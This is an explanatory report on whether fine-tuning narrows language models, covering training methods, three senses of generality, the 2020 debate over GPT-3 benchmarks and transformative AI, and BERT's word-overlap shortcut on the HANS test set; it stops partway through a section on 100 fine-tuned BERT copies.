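# Does fine-tuning a model for one task make it less general?

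## What fine-tuning is, and three meanings of "general"

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on examples of a chosen task. A shop that wants software to sort its customer emails, or a laboratory that wants a chatbot, rarely trains a model from scratch. It adjusts one that somebody has already trained on a vast amount of text, which costs far less and usually works well on the chosen task. The worry is that a model trained closely on one task may learn a solution that works only on inputs like its training examples, which would make it less useful for automating work than its test scores suggest. Whether this worry is justified depends on experimental results and on what "general" means, since people use the word in at least three ways.

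### From base model to fine-tuned model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The largest models have more than a trillion weights. Developers set the weights by pretraining. The model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. The result is called a base model.

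A base model only continues text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, latest edition September 2026) uses the example prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy. After fine-tuning on questions paired with answers, the model replies that the capital is Paris. According to Lambert, light fine-tuning mostly draws out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. Lambert thinks this no longer holds for frontier models, the most capable general models of their time, because their developers now use so much computing power in the later stages of training.

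The simplest kind of fine-tuning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects inputs, writes or gathers a target answer for each, and trains the model to reproduce the answers. For an input $x$ and a target answer made of the tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$, the loss (the number that training tries to make small) is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

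Here $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to the next target token, given the input and the target tokens before it. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the target tokens, and training averages it again over all the examples. Pretraining uses the same formula. According to Lambert, fine-tuning differs mainly in that it leaves the input tokens out of the loss, uses much narrower data, and changes the weights in steps ten to a hundred times smaller.

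Suppose the target answer to an email is the single token "Refund". If the model gives that token a probability of 5%, the loss is about 3.0. At 50% it is 0.69, at 95% it is 0.05, and it reaches zero only when the model is certain of the answer shown. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* that this ideal gives every other token a probability of zero, including tokens that would have been perfectly good answers. Each training step pushes the other tokens down in proportion to their current probabilities, so "Reimbursement", which would also be acceptable, gets the same push as "Delivery" if the two start out equally likely. Xie and colleagues argue that this strict imitation can make a model overconfident and disturb what it learned in pretraining. The formula also contains no term for how the model arrived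 at its answer, which will be important below.

Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces the given answers with a score. The model writes its own answers, a program or a second model marks them, and training makes the well-marked ones more likely. *Select and Improve* (2026) sets the two aims side by side. SFT maximises the log-probability of answers that somebody else supplied, while RL maximises

$$\sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x, y)]$$

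which is the average reward $R$ over answers $y$ drawn from the model itself, with $R$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For one-word labels the difference is slight. For drafting a reply to the customer it is large: SFT pulls the model towards one clerk's wording, and RL strengthens whichever of the model's own drafts scored well. In RL from human feedback, as Lambert explains, developers commonly add a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point.

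Few-shot prompting involves no training. The user puts some worked examples into the model's input, followed by a new case, and the model continues the pattern. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit in the input. The model's weights don't change, so the examples have no effect once they are removed from the input.

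LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way of carrying out fine-tuning, and developers use it for SFT and RL alike. A network stores its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix $W$ fixed and adds a correction, so that the model runs on

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices that training adjusts and $\gamma$ is a constant. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, put the saving at up to 10,000 times fewer trainable numbers. The AI company behind Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* points to a practical benefit: one server can hold a single base model together with many such corrections, one for each customer or task. Taking the correction away restores the original model. While it is in place, though, it can alter the model's behaviour on any input, so fixed original weights are no guarantee that old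 abilities survive.

### Tests from the same source and from another

To measure how well the email sorter works, the shop could take 10,000 old emails, set aside 1,000 at random, train the sorter on the rest and test it on those 1,000. This is an in-distribution test, meaning the test inputs come from the same source as the training examples. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, describe random splits like this as the normal practice in language research for decades. A good score guarantees only that the model will do well on average while the emails keep coming from the same kind of customer through the same channels.

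An out-of-distribution test uses inputs from a different source. The tester might take another company's emails, collect the shop's own emails in a new way, or add typing errors to the old ones.

With language models the line is blurry, because the base model has already read so much. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes that text new to such a model is hard to find. Its workaround was to train a small model from scratch on simple stories without typing errors, so that any typing error would be new. Nobody can do that with a commercial model. A solicitor's letter lies outside the shop's fine-tuning set, but the base model has probably seen thousands like it. If a fine-tuned model does well on such letters, fine-tuning may have taught it a broad rule, or it may have learned to handle them in pretraining. Only a comparison with the base model can begin to separate the two explanations.

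### Robustness, transfer and retention

Hupkes and colleagues found little agreement among researchers on what good generalisation is. They sorted the research into six types, including generalisation across tasks, languages and domains (kinds of text or subject). For fine-tuning, most of the confusion comes from treating three questions as one. To illustrate them, suppose the shop's model sorts emails into refunds, deliveries, complaints and everything else.

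Robustness means doing the trained task well on inputs unlike the training examples. Suppose the fine-tuned model is given a train operator's emails. The task and the four labels are the same, but the customers write about delays and seat reservations instead of shoes. (Robustness is broader here than in Hupkes and colleagues' list, which has a separate heading for generalisation across domains.) The model may do worse on these emails than on the shop's, but still much better than the base model did on them. Both comparisons are sensible; someone interested in what the model learned will look at the drop, while a train operator deciding whether to buy it will care more about the gain.

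Transfer means getting better at tasks the model wasn't trained on. Suppose a law firm wants letters sorted by type of claim, with labels the model never saw in training. If the model sorts them better after fine-tuning than before, that is transfer. There is some reason to hope for this, since the shop's task and the law firm's both involve working out what a writer mainly wants. The line between robustness and transfer depends on how one describes the task. If the law firm used the shop's four labels, the same letters would test robustness instead.

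Retention means keeping the abilities the model had before fine-tuning. Losing them is usually called forgetting. For example, the base model could write code to some degree, and the shop's emails gave it no practice at this, so one test of retention is whether the fine-tuned model can still write code.

Transfer and retention are both measured as the score on an untrained task after fine-tuning minus the score before. A rise counts as transfer and a fall as forgetting, so it is easy to confuse evidence about transfer with evidence about retention. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, complain that many comparisons of SFT with RL test whether the model kept its old abilities but not whether it gained new ones that carry over to other tasks.

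A model can also have one of the three properties and lack another. It might sort any company's emails without error but have lost all ability to program. That loss doesn't matter to the shop, which can use a different model for its website. A model that still writes excellent code but misfiles every email sent from a new phone app has perfect retention but is useless for the job. Both models can be called "less general", but only the second is a problem for the shop.

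### Two rules, one loss

The original worry is most directly about robustness, which training does not secure because more than one rule can fit the training examples. Suppose the shop's website has a refund button that puts the code "RF" into the subject line of the customer's email. Every refund email in the training set has the code, and no other email does. The rules "the customer wants money back" and "the subject line contains RF" then both fit all the examples. The second rule is a shortcut, meaning that it gives right answers on the training examples but is not the rule the task should teach.

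The SFT loss depends only on the probabilities the model gives to the target tokens on the training inputs. If a model that follows the meaning and a model that follows the code give the same probabilities on those inputs, they have the same loss, no matter how much they disagree about an email from the train operator, whose website has no such button. RL has the same problem, because both rules earn full reward on every training email. The random test on a thousand held-out emails doesn't solve it either, because those emails came through the same website.

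D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that score equally well on in-distribution data. Which one it returns is arbitrary and may depend on the random numbers that started the run. They distinguish this from a worse case, in which the shortcut fits the data better than the intended rule. If the shop's clerks had carelessly labelled by the code, even when a customer had pressed the wrong button, the code would predict their labels better than the customer's actual wishes would, and training would favour the shortcut.

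More emails from the same website wouldn't fix either problem. If the labels are correct, adding a few hundred refund requests typed without the button would help immediately, even with the same loss formula, because the code rule would get them wrong and its loss would rise.

When the training examples fit more than one rule, the model's starting point may influence which rule fine-tuning produces. A base model that already separates requests for money from other requests may need only a small change to arrive at the intended rule. This is a reason for optimism that doesn't apply to a network starting from random weights. But Brown and colleagues argued in 2020 that the scope for exploiting accidental patterns grows as models become more powerful and their training data becomes narrower. Fine-tuning a very large model on one company's inbox combines both conditions. We can't tell from theory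 alone whether the better starting point outweighs this risk.

### Specialists, assistants and transformative AI

"Fine-tuned model" has two senses, and confusing them leads to bad arguments. Brown and colleagues used "fine-tuning" for training on a dataset specific to one task, typically with thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. This produces a specialist model, like the shop's email sorter. Lukas Finnveden's 2020 post *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* refers to specialists when it contrasts two ways AI might transform society, either through a single general model used in many settings or through specialised models that automate one task at a time.

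But modern chat assistants are fine-tuned models too. Lambert says the early recipe for them used about 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers, followed by RL. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, begins with about a million examples that cover general requests, mathematics and programming. Some developers now train a group of specialist models first, then use them as teachers for one general model. The Chinese model Kimi K3 had nine such teachers, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 each had more than ten. So the claim that fine-tuning makes models narrow could be true of the email sorter and false of the assistant. The developers of both may have minimised the same loss, but the assistant's examples cover a broader range of tasks.

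The term "transformative AI" needs similar care. Karnofsky (2016) introduced it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It means AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. One of Karnofsky's more concrete tests was whether AI could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages. Because readers tended to imagine something smaller, Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* included charts of human welfare through history, on which the industrial revolution has a far larger effect than the Black Death and both world wars.

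The argument over fine-tuning uses an economic definition of transformative AI: AI that can do the vast majority of economically important tasks more cheaply than people. This definition doesn't specify how many models do the tasks. Karnofsky, too, allowed for transformative systems that lack many human abilities. A large collection of specialists could therefore qualify with no transfer between them and very poor retention, provided that each was robust enough to do its own job unsupervised.

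## The 2020 dispute over GPT-3, fine-tuning and transformative AI

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 as a base model with 175 billion weights and tested it by prompting, without fine-tuning it for any task. Later that year, Lukas Finnveden used its scores to estimate how much further developers would have to scale such models before the models mastered common language tests, and what that might imply for transformative AI. In a comment on Finnveden's post, a researcher in natural language processing (NLP) doubted that benchmark scores could support such estimates, whether the scores came from prompting or fine-tuning. The worry about "insufficiently general solutions" comes from that comment.

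### Why OpenAI relied on prompting

At the time, the usual way to do well on a language benchmark was to fine-tune a model on the benchmark's own training examples. Brown and colleagues wanted to move away from this for three reasons. First, fine-tuning requires a new labelled dataset for every task, which is hard to collect for something like critiquing a short story. Second, people, by contrast, usually need only an instruction and perhaps a couple of examples to learn a task. Third, because a fine-tuned model can learn accidental patterns in narrow data, one that reaches human level on a benchmark may be worse at the underlying task than its score suggests.

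"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, did not test whether fine-tuning made GPT-3 narrower. It left fine-tuning GPT-3 to future work, which it called promising, so its evidence of narrowness came from earlier research on other models. It also acknowledged that few-shot prompting had so far given much worse results than the best fine-tuning.

*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of eight language tasks after models had passed the estimated human score on GLUE, an easier benchmark. The table shows the size of the gap on these tasks by comparing GPT-3, which had 32 worked examples of each task in its prompt, with the best fine-tuned results of the time and the human estimates. Google's T5, a model with 11 billion weights, held the fine-tuned record.

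| Task | What the model has to do | GPT-3, few-shot | Best fine-tuned | Human estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question about a passage | 76.4 | 91.0 | 89.0 |
| CB | Decide whether a text supports a claim, contradicts it or neither | 75.6 | 96.9 | 98.9 |
| COPA | Choose the likelier cause or effect of an event | 92.0 | 94.8 | 100.0 |
| MultiRC | Mark each proposed answer about a paragraph as true or false | 75.4 | 88.2 | 81.8 |
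| ReCoRD | Fill in a missing name in a summary of a news story | 91.1 | 93.3 | 91.7 |
| RTE | Decide whether one text implies another | 69.0 | 92.5 | 93.6 |
| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 49.4 | 76.1 | 80.0 |
| WSC | Work out which noun a pronoun refers to | 80.1 | 93.8 | 100.0 |
| Average | | 71.8 | 89.0 | 89.8 |

(The MultiRC and ReCoRD figures are F1 scores, which penalise both missed answers and wrong ones. The others are accuracies. The averages also include second metrics that the table leaves out.)

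Given only 32 examples of each task, GPT-3 did slightly better overall than BERT-Large, an older Google model that scored 69.0 after fine-tuning on the benchmark's roughly 125,000 training examples. But on WiC it did no better than chance, and Brown and colleagues tried several wordings of the prompt without success. They noticed that GPT-3 was generally weak at comparing two pieces of text, which RTE and CB also require.

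### Extending the curves

Brown and colleagues had trained eight models of different sizes, the smallest with 125 million weights. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden chose not to plot accuracy against size and extend the line to forecast a larger model, because all eight had been trained on the same 300 billion tokens. That is much more than is efficient for the small models and makes them unusually good for their size, so the line would rise too slowly.

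Finnveden plotted accuracy against loss instead, meaning how badly each model predicted ordinary text it hadn't trained on. To make different tests comparable, the post rescales each accuracy $a$ as

$$s = \frac{a - r}{m - r}$$

where $r$ is the score from guessing and $m$ is the highest score anyone could expect. On a yes/no test with a maximum of 95%, for example, an accuracy of 80% becomes 0.67. Finnveden then averaged over eleven categories of test with equal weight, so that the ten arithmetic tests couldn't dominate.

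The next step was to estimate how much computation a lower loss would require. OpenAI had published scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier training runs that predict the loss from the number of weights $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$. Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, or roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ for GPT-3. For any target loss, one can therefore look for the combination of $N$ and $D$ that requires the fewest operations. The whole projection depends on the assumption that two models with the same loss will do about equally well on the benchmarks, even if one is small and trained on many tokens while the other is large and trained on few. Finnveden was willing to assume this.

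Eight data points are too few to determine the shape of a curve, so Finnveden drew both straight lines and S-shaped curves that flatten near the top. With either, near-perfect scores would take at least a thousand times GPT-3's computing power, at a cost of about $1 billion in 2020 prices. Finnveden thought they would more likely than not take 100,000 to a million times as much computing power as GPT-3, which would have cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Better algorithms might bring that down to $10–100 billion, and cheaper hardware over the following five to ten years to $1–10 billion.

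### From benchmark scores to human-level AI

A model with perfect scores on these tests would still only have answered short questions about language. To get from test scores to a forecast of human-level AI, Finnveden used a framework from Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines. It centers on a task's horizon length, which is how much data a training algorithm needs to tell whether a small change to the network has made it better or worse. For predicting text, the horizon is one token, which a person reads in about a quarter of a second. For a task like learning how to learn, it might be 100,000 times longer.

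In simplified form, the training cost is

$$C \propto N \times S(N) \times H$$

where $N$ is the number of weights the network needs to be about as good as a person, $S(N)$ is the number of training samples a network of that size needs, and $H$ is the horizon length. The model assumes that $N$ is similar for short and long tasks. Long tasks then need more training but not a much larger network.

This assumption made the benchmarks useful to Finnveden. If near-perfect scores mean roughly human-level ability at one-token tasks, the curves give an estimate of $N$, and the same $N$ should suffice for planning or research given enough training. The curves approached their ceiling near Cotra's median estimate for $N$, which Finnveden's post treats as some evidence that the median was about right. The evidence is weak, because Cotra's 80% interval ran from $3 \times 10^{11}$ to $10^{18}$ weights,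 and Finnveden wasn't sure that horizon length was a coherent idea.

The argument also depends on benchmark scores reflecting general ability. Models often beat benchmarks surprisingly quickly because the questions contain hidden statistical regularities. Finnveden therefore wrote that a fine-tuned model reaching human level on any one benchmark wouldn't be very impressive, but that a single model doing so on almost all of them, with at most 100 examples of each in its prompt, would be. With so few examples, a model has less chance to pick up accidental patterns, and success on so many benchmarks would suggest that it could also do many other tasks, some of them economically valuable, with similarly few examples in its prompt. Finnveden also found GPT-3 more impressive than its benchmark scores suggested, and took this as a sign that it wasn't solving the tests in an overly narrow way.

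### The researcher's reply

The NLP researcher agreed that GPT-3's solutions were probably more general than those of a fine-tuned model, but questioned how good they could become. GPT-3 learned to continue text found on the web. Given worked examples $e_1, \ldots, e_k$ and a new case $x$, it favours the answer that is likeliest as a continuation, while the user wants the answer that is likeliest to be correct:

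$$\arg\max_y \; p_{\text{text}}(y \mid e_1, \ldots, e_k, x) \quad \text{against} \quad \arg\max_y \; p_{\text{task}}(y \mid x)$$

Predicting text well and doing a task well coincide only where the patterns of web text match those of the task, so even a perfect predictor of text could fall short. If web pages listing emails with their categories were full of careless mistakes, for example, a perfect predictor would predict more of them. The researcher inferred that few-shot prompting might have a lower performance ceiling than people or models trained on the task.

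Fine-tuning partly removes this obstacle, because the training examples come from the task itself. Arguments about general-purpose learners might therefore apply better to fine-tuned models than to GPT-3. But fine-tuning brings back the risk of solutions that fit the dataset and little else. Finnveden's example was T5, which had roughly reached human level on SuperGLUE through fine-tuning but was no closer to being transformative than BERT. Finnveden was therefore concerned that the models that looked general might never become good enough, and that T5 and others that already scored well enough on benchmarks might not be general.

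Finnveden disputed the ceiling, arguing that a model that had fully learned how people use language would contain a model of the average person and could do whatever that person could do in writing. The researcher replied that the web contains documents people wrote for all sorts of reasons, rather than a record of average people carrying out tasks on request. Difficult cases may be so rare in it that a model gains almost nothing from learning to handle them. The researcher added that the user must then find a prompt that brings out the right behaviour, and that choosing representative prompts becomes as hard as choosing representative training data.

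I think the researcher had the stronger argument in principle, because the best prediction of text and the best answer to a question are different things. But it doesn't follow that the performance ceiling is low. GPT-3's failure on WiC fits the researcher's account, though the model could also have failed because it was too small.

### How good were the humans?

"Human level" on these benchmarks is a lower standard than it sounds. For GLUE, Nangia and Bowman (*Human vs. Muppet*, 2019) hired non-experts who learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples. These workers averaged 87.1, which Nangia and Bowman called a conservative estimate. SuperGLUE took four of its human scores from earlier papers and hired crowdworkers for the rest. According to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), these crowdworkers practised on 30 examples, and the scores are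 based on the majority vote of five workers on 100 test questions per task.

With 100 questions, a score of 89% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the fine-tuned models' two-point lead over people on BoolQ could easily be due to chance. Majority voting raises the human scores, because five people voting usually beat one person working alone, so the estimates of human performance aren't uniformly too low.

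Besides sampling error, the researcher objected that many questions in these datasets are ambiguous and that the annotators had no business reason or wider context to guide their choice. A company that cared about the result wouldn't trust people or models to do the job under those conditions. Suppose 80% of the questions on a yes/no test are clear and the official answers to the rest are effectively random. A careful person will score about 90%, and so will a model that gets the clear questions right and guesses the others, even if it has no idea why somebody might prefer one reading to another. Differences above that level don't show which model is better, and the researcher called it a noise ceiling. On WiC, the human estimate is only 80%.

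### Reliability and software

Even an accurate model has to fit into a working business. The researcher noted that people in many jobs help make the rules, justify their decisions and answer for mistakes, which is harder to automate than turning an input into an output. A journalist, for example, decides what is newsworthy and whether to trust a source, and agrees with that source on what to print. The researcher saw similar problems in accounting, management and programming.

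Finnveden thought an error rate of 0.1% to 1% would be acceptable for a lot of routine work. For example, someone who orders food every day might get the wrong meal about once a year. Finnveden also guessed that 90% accuracy on a benchmark corresponded to at least 99% in ordinary use, because benchmark questions tend to be unusually hard. The researcher disagreed, arguing that researchers choose benchmarks that are easy to run and allow steady progress, and that some high-scoring models failed within minutes when people tried their own questions.

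Errors do more harm in software, because other programs rely on a component's output and may act on a mistake before anyone notices it. If a job needs 20 steps in a row, and each independently succeeds 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds only 82% of the time. The researcher gave customer service as an example. To automate it, a company would have to describe its policies, and everything its staff can do in its computer systems, in a form that a program can use. It might then find that customers were just as happy with a web page. Finnveden replied that an AI could use the same interfaces as people if necessary, so this work is only an upper limit on the difficulty.

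They disagreed less about the larger claim than the long exchange suggests. Finnveden agreed that a scaled-up GPT-3 with excellent scores couldn't replace journalists or accountants, and that automating routine assistant work wouldn't by itself amount to transformative AI.

### Finnveden's answer on fine-tuning

In the last part of the exchange, Finnveden argued that fine-tuning on representative data is very powerful, and more so the narrower the task. Most benchmarks are narrower than the jobs people want to automate, so a high score after fine-tuning is poor evidence that a model could do those jobs. Few-shot prompting gives a model too little data to learn an overly narrow way of doing well on the test, so the test questions can serve as a sample of all the questions of similar difficulty that someone might ask.

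Yet Finnveden expected real automation to come through fine-tuning, perhaps with RL from human feedback. Jobs vary more than benchmarks do, and each example may be much longer, while a prompt can hold only a limited number of them. A company would also have no reason to wait for a model that could learn the job from a prompt if it could fine-tune an existing one sooner. Finnveden treated few-shot scores as a measure of a model's capabilities and fine-tuning as the way to apply them to real work.

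It is consistent to distrust the test scores of fine-tuned models and still rely on such models to do particular jobs. A score on pronoun questions is weak evidence that a model can handle refunds, but a model trained on refunds only has to handle refunds. It does need to be robust, though. Finnveden had mentioned bird recognition as something machine learning does well, and the researcher used the same example to show why robustness is difficult. The owner of a bird-recognition program has to decide whether cartoon birds count, or photographs of pictures of birds, and will keep meeting cases that nobody thought of. People settle these by asking what the business needs. Finnveden had pointed out, correctly, that machine learning doesn't require anyone to write down the rule, only to recognise a right answer, but this helps only with cases that somebody has seen and put into the training data.

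The method for judging a job was to split it into subtasks and ask whether each looked easier or harder than the benchmark questions that models had mastered. Finnveden admitted that this was vague. It is unclear how to split the job, or how 50 examples in a prompt compare with 5,000 fine-tuning examples of something slightly different.

### Was T5 narrow, or was SuperGLUE?

The T5 example is weaker evidence against fine-tuning than it first appears. T5 scored 89.0 on the eight tasks, close to the human score of 89.8, but the economy did not noticeably change. This may be because T5 had learned shortcuts, or because it had learned the tasks properly but there is little demand for them.

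The crowdworkers who set the human score on SuperGLUE have the general intelligence of ordinary people. If employers could hire a million of them for almost nothing, but only to answer SuperGLUE questions, this wouldn't transform the economy either, because even an unlimited supply of right answers to these questions isn't worth very much. So we can't infer from the lack of a transformation whether T5's solutions were narrow.

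The benchmark's rules support the same conclusion, because they let entrants fine-tune a separate model for each task, as Wang and colleagues did with copies of BERT. A high average score can therefore come from eight specialist models, so it isn't evidence for or against transfer or retention.

Some of the training sets were also small. CB has 250 training examples and COPA has 400, and the best fine-tuned scores on them were 96.9 and 94.8. Finnveden's reason for trusting few-shot results, that a model can't find many accidental patterns in 100 examples, applies to 250 examples almost as well. (Entrants could add other data, so the winning models may have seen more.)

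Testing whether T5 was narrow would require keeping the task and changing the inputs. The researcher recommended doing this with contrast sets, which make small edits to a question that should change the answer, and adversarial tests, which search for questions that people agree on and the model gets wrong. Models did much worse on such tests than on ordinary ones, and controlled experiments on BERT, described later in this report, show how a shortcut can cause this gap. These results are directly relevant to fine-tuning, whereas the T5 example mainly shows that SuperGLUE was a poor guide to economic value. The researcher said nearly as much in the same comment, concluding that models had probably hit the limits of the benchmark.

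Finnveden's preference for few-shot scores also has a gap. Success on dozens of tests is impressive because one model manages all of them without special preparation for each. A fine-tuned model that did well on dozens of tasks outside its training data would be just as impressive. Finnveden and the researcher mostly compared a base model with specialized models, and the researcher mentioned training on a very large mixture of tasks only in passing.

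### The forecasts six years on

*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) records that Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 90.3 on SuperGLUE, above the human estimate of 89.8, less than two years after the benchmark's launch. Wang and colleagues had expected the gap between models and humans to be hard to close. The researcher was right that the benchmark was nearly solved and that solving it would change little. Finnveden, who put little trust in fine-tuned scores, had no reason to expect otherwise.

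Finnveden's curves are harder to check. They describe base models given at most 100 examples in the prompt, while commercial chat assistants have had much further training, so a high score from an assistant doesn't confirm the forecast. A fair test would need a recent base model and benchmark questions that weren't in its training text. The lowest cost estimate also relied on hardware getting cheaper over five to ten years, a period that runs until 2030.

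Finnveden was largely right that developers would use fine-tuning and human feedback to tell models what to do, as today's chat assistants show. But Finnveden also doubted that anyone would automate a job by describing it to a powerful language model with ten examples. That doubt now looks only partly justified, since many companies give an assistant written instructions and never fine-tune it themselves. Prompting is far more useful to these customers because the developer has already fine-tuned the model broadly. The researcher's ceiling concerned pure text predictors, so it doesn't apply to these fine-tuned products.

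On jobs, the researcher expected machine learning to raise productivity a lot, but thought the last 10% of a dependable system would take a lot of software engineering and knowledge of the business. Finnveden thought near-perfect benchmark scores would probably not be enough to automate most of the economy, but would be more than enough for customer service and routine assistant work, which companies might still need years to automate. People still do most paid work, which fits both forecasts. To tell which forecast was better, we would need to know why particular projects succeed or stall, and whether the obstacle is the model or the software and business around it. People debating the economics of automation today have better data on this question than benchmarks provide.

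## BERT and the word-overlap shortcut

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) showed that a fine-tuned model can score well on the usual test and still fail on very simple sentences. The NLP researcher doubted benchmarks in 2020 because of results like this. The model was BERT, which is pretrained to fill in hidden words in a sentence, rather than to predict the next word as GPT-3 is. To fine-tune BERT for a task, a developer adds a small classifier that turns BERT's internal numbers into a choice between labels, then trains the two together.

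### Who paid whom?

The task was natural language inference, the same kind of task as RTE and CB in SuperGLUE. The model labels a pair of sentences "entailment" if the first (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), "contradiction" if the premise rules out the hypothesis, and "neutral" otherwise. For example, living in Carrollton neither implies nor rules out having a house there, so a pair of sentences making those two claims is neutral.

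BERT learned the task from MNLI, a dataset with 392,702 training examples. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses after reading the premises. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020), Min, McCoy and colleagues suspect that the workers often saved effort by reusing the premise's words when writing a sentence that it implied.

That habit makes a shortcut possible. The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" implies the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge." A model can classify this pair correctly by working out who paid whom, or just by checking that the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. But the premise "The actor was paid by the judge" contains the same words and doesn't imply that the actor paid the judge. A model that only checks the words will wrongly classify this pair as an implication too.

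McCoy and colleagues tested for three such shortcuts, each a special case of the one before. Under the word-overlap rule, a premise implies any sentence made from its words. Under the subsequence rule, it implies any sentence formed by an unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced." Under the constituent rule, it implies any sentence that is a complete grammatical unit within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept."

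### How little the training set punished the shortcut

The word-overlap rule is right on 2,158 of the 2,419 MNLI training examples where it applies, or 89%. The 261 exceptions are weak evidence against it, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis (for example, "I don't care" and "I care"). A model can handle those with a second crude rule about negation, without learning any grammar.

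The rule applies to only 0.6% of the training set, so the loss hardly depends on whether a model follows it. Suppose a model gives "entailment" a probability of 89% on every such example. Treating the answer as a simple yes or no, its average loss on these examples is

$$-(0.89 \ln 0.89 + 0.11 \ln 0.11) \approx 0.35$$

Understanding these sentences perfectly would bring this down to zero, but would lower the average loss over the whole training set by only about 0.002. The intended rule fits the data only very slightly better than the shortcut.

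A randomly held-out test set has the same weakness. MNLI's development set, which researchers test on because the official test labels are secret, has 9,815 examples. If counterexamples to the word-overlap rule are as rare there as in the training set, it contains only six or seven.

### BERT on HANS

McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS to expose the shortcuts. It has 30 sentence templates, and a program filled each one with different words to make 1,000 examples. Each of the three rules gives the right answer on five templates and the wrong answer on another five. The researchers chose vocabulary so that any of the people in the sentences could plausibly do any of the actions, because a model might otherwise reject a hypothesis merely for being absurd, such as a book reading a student. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

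BERT scored 84% on MNLI. The table shows its accuracy on HANS beside the training counts for each rule. (The word-overlap counts include the subsequence counts, which include the constituent counts.)

| Rule | MNLI examples for | MNLI examples against | BERT on HANS where the rule is right | BERT on HANS where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 99% | 4% |
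| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 98% | 16% |

BERT's accuracy was 0% when the subject and object swapped places, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge." But it didn't always follow the rule. It was right on 39% of examples like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist," which doesn't imply that the actor saw the doctor.

The sentences weren't too hard for people. Three linguists averaged 97%, and crowdworkers who passed simple control questions averaged 76%. The crowdworkers did about equally well on both labels, whereas BERT made nearly all its errors on non-entailment.

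Three other networks, trained on MNLI without BERT's pretraining, scored even lower than BERT where the word-overlap rule was wrong, at 1% or 2%. So models can also learn the shortcut without fine-tuning. Pretraining may have made BERT somewhat less reliant on it, although BERT's design also differed from theirs.

### Was the model or the data at fault?

Earlier evidence suggests that BERT's failure wasn't due to an inability to tell subjects from objects. In *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, Goldberg hid the verb in sentences like "the game that the guard hates is bad" and checked whether BERT ranked "is" above "are," which requires identifying the game as the subject. Without fine-tuning, the version of BERT that later failed on HANS chose correctly in 89% of these sentences. On Wikipedia sentences with a misleading noun between the subject and the verb, it was correct 97% of the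 time.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, about 8% of the size of MNLI. BERT's accuracy rose to 100% in all six categories, and its MNLI score didn't drop. But the new examples used the same templates as the test, so BERT could have memorized the templates. When the experimenters left some templates out of training, the results on those templates were mixed. Accuracy stayed at 0% on passive sentences but rose from 25% to 97% on sentences like "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors," which doesn't imply that the doctors saw the manager.

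Min and colleagues got a similar improvement from far fewer examples. They took sentences from MNLI itself, swapped the subject and object, and labeled the result as not implied by the original. Adding 101 of these examples brought BERT's accuracy on HANS's swapped sentences to 53%, and adding 405, about 0.1% of the training set, brought it to 100%. Adding 1,215 raised accuracy on all the examples where the word-overlap rule is wrong from 28% to 73%, including large gains on constructions the added examples didn't contain. This suggests that BERT already represented much of the relevant grammar and that a small number of examples was enough to make it use that knowledge for this task.

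Passives were again the exception, at only 13%. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT may not have learned enough about them in pretraining. But BERT mastered passives when the 30,000 added examples included them, so the network could learn them, and the failure was mostly due to the training data.

### One hundred copies of BERT

The 0% on swapped sentences came from a single fine-tuned model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI to see how much that result depended on chance, and reported the experiment in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and were trained on the same examples. They differed only in the classifier's random starting weights and the order of the examples.

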